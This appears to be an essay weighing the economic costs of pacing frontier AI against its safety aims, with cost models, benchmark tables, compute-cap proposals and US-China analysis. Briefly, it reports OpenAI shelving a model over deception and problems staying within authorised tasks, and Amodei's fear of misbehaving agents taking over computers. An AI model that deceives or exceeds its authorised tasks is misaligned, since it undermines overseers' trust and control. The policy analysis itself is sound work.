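On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, a newer model of this kind that anyone can download. Amazon (2026) tested it on coding tasks from its own businesses, ranging from retail to chip design. Ergo completed 65 percent of them and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 completed 85 percent. Ergo cost a tenth as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

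How much a firm would lose by using Ergo instead depends on what it does with the failures. Say an attempt costs 10 with Opus and 1 with Ergo, the firm can easily tell when a model has failed, and a programmer charges 500 to do the job instead. For 100 tasks the bills are:

- 50,000 with programmers alone
- 17,600 with Ergo, and programmers for the 35 failures
- 8,500 with Opus, and programmers for the 15 failures

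A firm that used Opus and lost all AI would be 41,500 worse off. If it lost only Opus and could still use Ergo, it would be 9,100 worse off, so a limit that allowed Ergo would preserve 78 percent of the benefit. The firm would prefer Ergo for small jobs anyway, such as a task worth 5, because an attempt with Opus costs 10.

Many people are also far from using everything their current models can do. Half of the people in the chatbot survey said AI supported 10 percent of their work or less, and only 12 percent said it supported more than half. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption implies that a company loses little when a new model is delayed if it has yet to find a good use for the previous one.

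Slow uptake only postpones the loss from a limit, though. If companies take three years to absorb a new model, most of the harm from holding back a 2026 model would come in 2029, and a government looking at the first two years might wrongly conclude that its limit had done little harm. Uptake may also speed up. Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled.

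### What older models cannot do

Amazon's announcement also contains evidence that the newest models matter a great deal for some work. It compares Ergo with another downloadable model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, and with two generations of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Scores are the percentage of tasks completed at the first attempt. DeepSWE tests software engineering, and Terminal-Bench Science tests scientific computing.

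| Model | Amazon's own tasks | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (previous generation) | 40.8 | 60.1 | 9.0 |
| GPT-5.5 (previous generation) | 55.3 | 69.2 | 6.3 |
| Opus 5.5 (current generation) | 85.3 | 71.3 | 61.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra (current generation) | 80.8 | 71.2 | 67.9 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (downloadable) | 58.6 | 77.9 | 35.7 |
| Ergo (downloadable) | 65.4 | 74.2 | 21.3 |

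If the most capable models were held back, users would seem to lose nothing on DeepSWE but a lot on the science tasks. On DeepSWE, OpenAI's current model beats its previous one by only two points, and the downloadable models beat both. On the science tasks, OpenAI's score rose from 6 to 68 in a single generation, and the best downloadable model scores about half of that. If the firm in the example had 100 science tasks instead, it would pay 39,600 with Ergo and 20,500 with Opus. Losing Opus would cost it 19,100, which is 65 percent of what it would lose without any AI.

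Ergo also did better than both previous-generation models on Amazon's tasks. A limit set at the level of those older models would therefore have ruled out Ergo too, even though it is cheap.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, shows the same kind of jump on paid freelance work. It measures how often AI agents complete real projects at least as well as the human professional did. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the next-best models in the same table, reached about 21 percent.

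A low success rate can make an agent worthless, because the customer pays for failed attempts and has to check every result. Take 100 projects that would each cost 500 from a freelancer, and let each AI attempt cost 50, including the check. Customers save money only if the agent succeeds more than 10 percent of the time:

| Success rate | Saving on 100 projects |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | None, since using the agent costs 3,750 more than it saves |
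| 21% | 5,500 |
| 41.3% | 15,650 |

The best agents of October 2025 were therefore no substitute for this work, and a freeze at that date would have cost customers the whole 15,650. Roughly doubling the success rate, from 21 to 41 percent, nearly triples the saving. Part of the saving is income that freelancers lose, so the gain to society is smaller.

In mathematics, the newest models have done things no person had managed. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models found the proof on 18 October 2026. It also settles two other central questions in every dimension, including the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room a needle needs to turn around. Human mathematicians had settled that conjecture in three dimensions only the year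 before. In November, AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about how prime numbers are distributed that had been open since 1859. Mathematicians had used earlier models for years without getting such results, so limiting models to that earlier level would very probably have delayed these proofs.

It's hard to put a price on that delay. Few people would pay to have the Kakeya conjecture settled a year sooner, and advances in pure mathematics can take decades to become useful, if they ever do. But if the same ability carries over to engineering or drug design, the proofs are an early sign of much larger benefits that a consumer survey couldn't measure.

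The loss also depends on whether a government restricts training or only public release. The startup Physical Superintelligence used an Anthropic model that was unavailable to the public to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, an open problem about the limits of quantum computers (The Quantum Insider, *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, 2026). The company could still have found its proof if only public release had been restricted, but a restriction on training would have kept the model from existing.

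### A loss that starts near zero and grows

On the day a limit takes effect, nobody loses anything, because the newest permitted model is also the newest model. The gap opens as time passes and developers would have improved on it. The survey figures allow a rough projection for consumers. A rise of $26.50 per user in eight months is about $40 a year, which comes to $55 billion a year for the 115 million American users of March 2026. Suppose that pace continues, better models account for all of it, and the number of users stays the same:

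| Years since the freeze | Yearly value of frozen models | Yearly value if models had kept improving | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $172 billion | $172 billion | 0% |
| 1 | $172 billion | $227 billion | 24% |
| 2 | $172 billion | $282 billion | 39% |
| 3 | $172 billion | $337 billion | 49% |
| 5 | $172 billion | $447 billion | 62% |

Over the first year, users would lose about $28 billion, or 14 percent of the benefit they would otherwise have had. On these numbers, a limit would preserve most of AI's benefits for about three years, but not after that. The projection probably overstates the loss for ordinary chatbot users and understates it for people who do difficult technical work.

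The loss also depends on when models are frozen. In December 2024 Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran a smaller survey of 502 people, in which the median user would have accepted 52 cents to give up AI for a month. By March 2026 the median was $11.48. If better models caused that rise, a freeze in December 2024 would have lost the typical user about 95 percent of the value they got from AI 15 months later.

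The gap would also open sooner if progress sped up. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads a METR study as evidence that Anthropic's models are already improving at least twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research. If the value of AI to consumers also grew twice as fast, they would lose half of that value after about 18 months of a freeze. That assumption is very uncertain, because faster progress on technical tasks may do little for someone who uses a chatbot for recipes.

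Other restrictions would cause smaller losses than a freeze. If a rule kept public models one year behind the frontier and progress was steady, users would lose about $55 billion a year, and that figure would not grow. Pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth in frontier models' capabilities without halting development, would cause a loss between these two. At half speed, the loss would take three years to reach the 24 percent that a freeze would cause in one.

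### The model that OpenAI shelved

There has been one small real case. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported problems with deception and with staying within authorised tasks.

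Users still had GPT-6 Astra, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so they waited a month or two at most. At the survey's upper bound, being one month behind costs each user about $3.30 a month, or $380 million a month across the country. That estimate would apply if every company had stopped releasing stronger models, but only OpenAI held one back, and anyone who wanted a stronger model could switch to Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in early November. The actual loss to consumers was probably a small fraction of $380 million, though businesses that had planned around the October release may have lost more.

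Little was lost by waiting, largely because OpenAI had a better model nearly ready. If each new model had shown the same faults, the company would have had to choose between releasing a faulty one and letting the gap grow.

### Would slower progress speed up adoption?

The calculations so far have assumed that holding back new models does not increase the benefits of existing ones. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, argues that people who want AI to spread quickly should favour pacing, because it would speed up useful adoption.

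The argument is most plausible where adopting a model takes a lot of work. Suppose a hospital spends 60 on testing a model and training its staff, and then gains 10 a month from using it. The hospital needs to keep the model for more than six months to come out ahead. If the developer retires each model after four months, the hospital loses 20 and would be better off not adopting it. If models last a year, it gains 60. Slower frontier development would give more organisations time to earn back what they spend on adoption.

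Thompson reaches a related conclusion while rejecting the safety case for pacing. He writes that models have improved so fast that "overhangs" have formed, including a gap between what models can do and what customers do with them. He argues that slower improvement would give AI companies time to close that gap. He thinks Amodei's call to pace the frontier is sincere but also good for Anthropic's business. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, also doubts that a costly race to build the biggest model is the best sales pitch. An AI company that says little would be lost by pacing may be right, but it also has a commercial reason to say so.

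A weakness in Rao's case is that developers could keep old models on sale for longer while still releasing new ones. The hospital would get the stability it needs, and a laboratory could still use the latest model. The argument is therefore at least as good a case for long-term support of old models as it is for pacing. Use of AI has also grown quickly while the frontier moved fast, so rapid progress can't be putting off most users, though it may be deterring hospitals and banks.

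Pacing could help existing users more directly by freeing computing power. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies disclose how they divide their computing and shift it away from making models more capable. In their illustration, the share that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. Companies could use the extra computing to cut prices or relax usage limits. People who run agents would benefit most, because agents need so much computing that Thompson expects all the data centres under construction to be used.

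The gain would offset only part of the loss. If the extra computing raised the value of existing models by 10 percent, American consumers would gain about $17 billion a year. On the projection above, a freeze would cancel that out in about four months, and progress at half speed would do so in less than eight.

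## Can limits be kept to the most capable models?

A capability limit gives up few of AI's benefits only if a government can hold back the strongest models and leave the rest alone. This became a practical question in 2026, when more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, they asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodei took up the phrase in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also called for pacing. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks governments will probably try pacing soon but complains that nobody knows what it would mean in practice.

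### Counting training compute

Existing rules mostly use training compute to decide which models they cover. The European Union puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and President Biden's order set its threshold at 10²⁶. Regulators like this measure because a developer knows the figure before training starts, and because it spares small companies.

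Such a threshold can miss models at the frontier. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outsiders had typically guessed too high. A lower threshold would catch these models, but also older, weaker ones whose developers used computing power less efficiently.

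Developers also keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. Researchers at Epoch AI estimate that the amount needed falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two to keep covering models of the same ability. The second figure is below the European threshold.

Whether limits can be kept to the most capable models depends on which danger they are meant to prevent. If people mainly fear that the newest models will start to improve themselves, regulators can keep watching the largest training runs and ignore abilities that older models already have. But if they fear that someone will use a model to make a weapon, the ability is just as dangerous once models that have it become cheap to build. The limits then have to cover smaller and smaller developers, and more and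 more harmless models fall under them.

### Measuring ability directly

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a limit based on how well a model predicts text. Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining it learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, and in reinforcement learning it gets rewards for good answers. The usual score for pretraining is perplexity, and lower is better. A model that always gives the right next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. Pachocki suggested that companies agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they can understand and monitor their models better.

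The score leaves out everything a model learns in the second stage. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same score after pretraining, but o3 reached 149 on an index of capabilities and GPT-4o reached 127. Pachocki's limit would give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

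Companies could also game the perplexity score. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to any word containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. They would still welcome the limit as a first standard that others could improve.

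A capability threshold is defined by the dangerous ability itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how this works for biological weapons. Evaluators ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds. The developer decides in advance how much help from the model would be too much.

Such trials are rarely precise. Suppose 3 of 30 novices succeed without the model and 6 of 30 succeed with it. By the usual statistical standard, the model may have given no help, or it may have raised the success rate by almost 30 percentage points. Developers used to rely partly on easier evidence, showing that a model failed tests a dangerous model would pass. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes how models now do too well on many of those tests for the results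 to be reassuring. A regulator who bans every model that might be over the threshold will therefore hold back some safe ones.

Even a perfect test could not separate the good uses of an ability from the bad ones. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems, using its models for much of the search. An attacker could use the same skill to break in. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters for misuse.

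Filters are narrower than a ban, but they also stop honest users. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 95 percent of those and blocks 1 percent of honest requests. Out of a million requests, it stops 95 dangerous ones and about 10,000 honest ones. The people it blocks would mostly be security engineers and biologists, who have the most to gain from a strong model in their fields.

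AI Futures Project would eventually like governments to limit risk directly. Independent assessors with access to each company would estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and the company would have to keep it below a maximum, such as 1 percent a month. A company could then go faster whenever it could show that doing so was safe. But three companies each running a 1 percent monthly risk would together reach a 40 percent chance of catastrophe in about 17 months. The group accepts that 1 percent a month is enormously high by aviation standards, and that a government could abuse a system that relies on assessors' judgement.

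### A waiting period for self-improvement

Amodei's two essays concentrate on what companies do with a new model before they build the next one. In September he asked for three things:

- independent evaluators working inside each company
- common limits on the speed of progress among companies in democratic countries
- an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments, including China's

He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving agents could take over computers across the internet.

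In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for a law, which Parekh summarises in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could block training as well as release. Capability thresholds would stop any model whose safety and security had not kept up with its abilities. Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

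His most original proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to help build its successor. Customers could use the model in the meantime, so they would give up nothing at first. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

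A waiting period sacrifices little, but it may not achieve much either. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays were this short because researchers could keep using the previous model, which was only slightly worse. Both are well short of the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September. Anthropic's version dismayed Häggström (2026), who supposes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that six more generations of models might lead to a dangerous level of ability, in which case the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

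AI Futures Project suggests a longer version, in which companies could use a model for AI research only once it is at least nine months old. The public would get each new model before the company's own researchers could use it. Auditors would have to decide which of a model's tasks count as AI research, which is probably harder than checking a model's age.

### Moving computing power from research to customers

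Larsen and Dean would limit how much computing power companies spend on making models more capable. Their system has four steps:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, including who started it, on which chips and for how long.
2. People and AI systems classify each job according to whether it helps to make models more capable.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of a random sample of the other research projects.
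4. An independent auditor checks the figures.

The company then moves computing power out of capabilities research. Their illustration looks like this, with rounding leaving the columns slightly short of 100 percent:

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research on capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
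| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities work, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion, the point at which AI improves itself so fast that its abilities quickly surpass those of people, by a year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers sometime in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

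The proposal fits the cost argument better than a ban on strong models, because customers get more of the models that already exist. But it isn't easy to enforce, because a company could rent chips elsewhere, train on its customers' conversations or label work on capabilities as something else. On their website, Larsen and Dean say that the basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but stricter auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all computing power, a company with a 15 percent cap might be using 21 percent.

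The cap would also restrict some useful work, because Larsen and Dean would apply it to any research that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. AI Futures Project instead proposes reserving perhaps 25 percent of computing power for safety research and making companies publish the results. A company would then gain little by disguising capabilities work as safety work, since its competitors could read it.

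Frontier research is expensive, and companies pay for it partly with money from investors who expect better models. Under the illustration, a company has 2.7 times as much computing power to sell, so its revenue rises unless the price falls by more than 63 percent. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla 2026) found that demand for AI output is growing much faster than supply, so a fall that steep looks unlikely at first. It could happen later if every company were selling models of about the same ability, because they would compete mainly on price.

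The AI industry can hardly afford to lose revenue. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) cites a Gartner forecast that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion from it. *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race* (Hsiao, 2026) notes that a coordinated slowdown could give companies some financial relief. But a company that slowed down alone would probably lose customers to its rivals, and would then have a strong reason to ask for exemptions or cut its spending on safety.

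Larsen and colleagues also warn that when a cap ends, companies could switch all their computing power back to research at once and quickly make up much of the lost progress. Governments would therefore have to lift the cap gradually or keep it for longer than planned, and in either case people would forgo more benefits.

### If rivals don't follow

A year's delay is enough only if people can make AI safe within about a year. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that this would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, which AI Futures Project puts at four to eight months. The group thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods.

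In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), published by the research institute Forethought, Parrack argues that America's lead over China in computing power matters more than its lead in months. The United States has about nine times as much computing power as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese one, which Parrack estimates would make its research about 1.9 times as fast. American companies could therefore put much of their computing power into safety and still keep up. If the two countries had equally good models, the United States could also run at least nine times as many copies, in the economy or the armed forces. Pacing would also give companies time to protect their models from theft, which could quickly erase the American lead.

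Parrack estimates that research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power, and the table uses this to compare the proposed limits. It assumes that a Chinese company spends 64 percent of its computing power on capabilities, as in Larsen and Dean's illustration, and is equally skilled. The 5 percent row is the share that would be left for capabilities under AI Futures Project's suggested minimums for customers and safety research.

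| Share an American company spends on capabilities | Its research speed if it has 3.5 times the computing power | Its research speed if the Chinese company has as much |
|---|---|---|
| 64% (no limit) | 1.9 times the Chinese company's | Equal |
| 19% | About equal | 0.5 times |
| 15% | 0.9 times | 0.5 times |
| 5% | 0.5 times | 0.3 times |

By Parrack's figures, the American company would lose only about a tenth of a month of its lead each month under a 15 percent cap. Under a 5 percent cap, a six-month lead would last about a year.

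Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail. China might pool its computing power while American companies could not. Four Chinese companies together would have more computing power than any one American company, so the last column of the table would apply. American companies might be able to pool theirs too, but Amodei says some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Export controls on advanced chips might also fail, and the last column would apply again. A 15 percent cap would then slow an American company to about half its rival's speed.

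The remaining worry is that the United States could lose its lead by accident. Nobody outside China knows exactly how fast Chinese companies are moving, and an agency that tracked them only through released models could notice their progress too late. AI Futures Project answers that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. That is true as long as the chips are available, but speeding up would mean abandoning the limit just when AI was most dangerous.

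I don't think computing power alone settles the case for either side. Parrack's argument is good support for a moderate cap lasting about a year, but weak support for a strict cap or a delay of many years. Competition also makes a narrow limit wider, because a government that slows its own companies will want stricter controls on chip exports. Amodei asks for both. Chipmakers and foreign customers would then bear part of the cost of a rule meant for a few American companies.

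### AI 2040 and a delay of many years

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project proposes dealing with competition through an international agreement. The United States and China would pace AI development together, as part of a wider set of policies. The group thinks American limits alone could gain at most a year or so, while an agreement could gain "years and potentially decades".

The plan needs far more checking than a domestic cap. Countries would adapt data centres that could then run existing models but not train new ones. Companies would publish all their AI research, so that nobody could gain much from doing it secretly. Under a long agreement, many chips would not be used for capabilities research, and a country that broke the agreement could use them to race ahead. The group therefore proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" as a deterrent.

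Falling compute requirements for training are a serious problem for this plan. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) points out that publishing research is safe only if inspectors can monitor every group of chips large enough to use it. If most Claude models needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations, that group may be smaller than the planners assumed. Another user replied that Anthropic's strongest models probably needed more. But Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and if methods kept improving sixfold a year, it would take only about 280 to 2,800 in two years. Inspectors would then have to look for much smaller sites, including ones that universities and ordinary companies use for other work.

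A longer delay also forgoes more, because the gap between the permitted models and the ones people would otherwise have had widens every year.

How much people would lose also depends on what governments prepare beforehand. AI Futures Project shares Barnett's worry about switching chips off. It warns that if countries had to agree on a pause quickly, each might have to shut down the large majority of its AI chips temporarily.

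Leicht expects haste to do harm within a single country too. He thinks that if politicians become alarmed before a careful policy is ready, they will use a crude one, such as shutting down a company or two or banning new models altogether. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes deciding in advance which kinds of automated AI research are too risky. If companies crossed that line, the government would encourage them to move computing power and staff into other work, such as spreading existing AI more widely. The AI Futures Project wants companies to start practising now by reserving 5 to 20 percent of their computing power for safety research.
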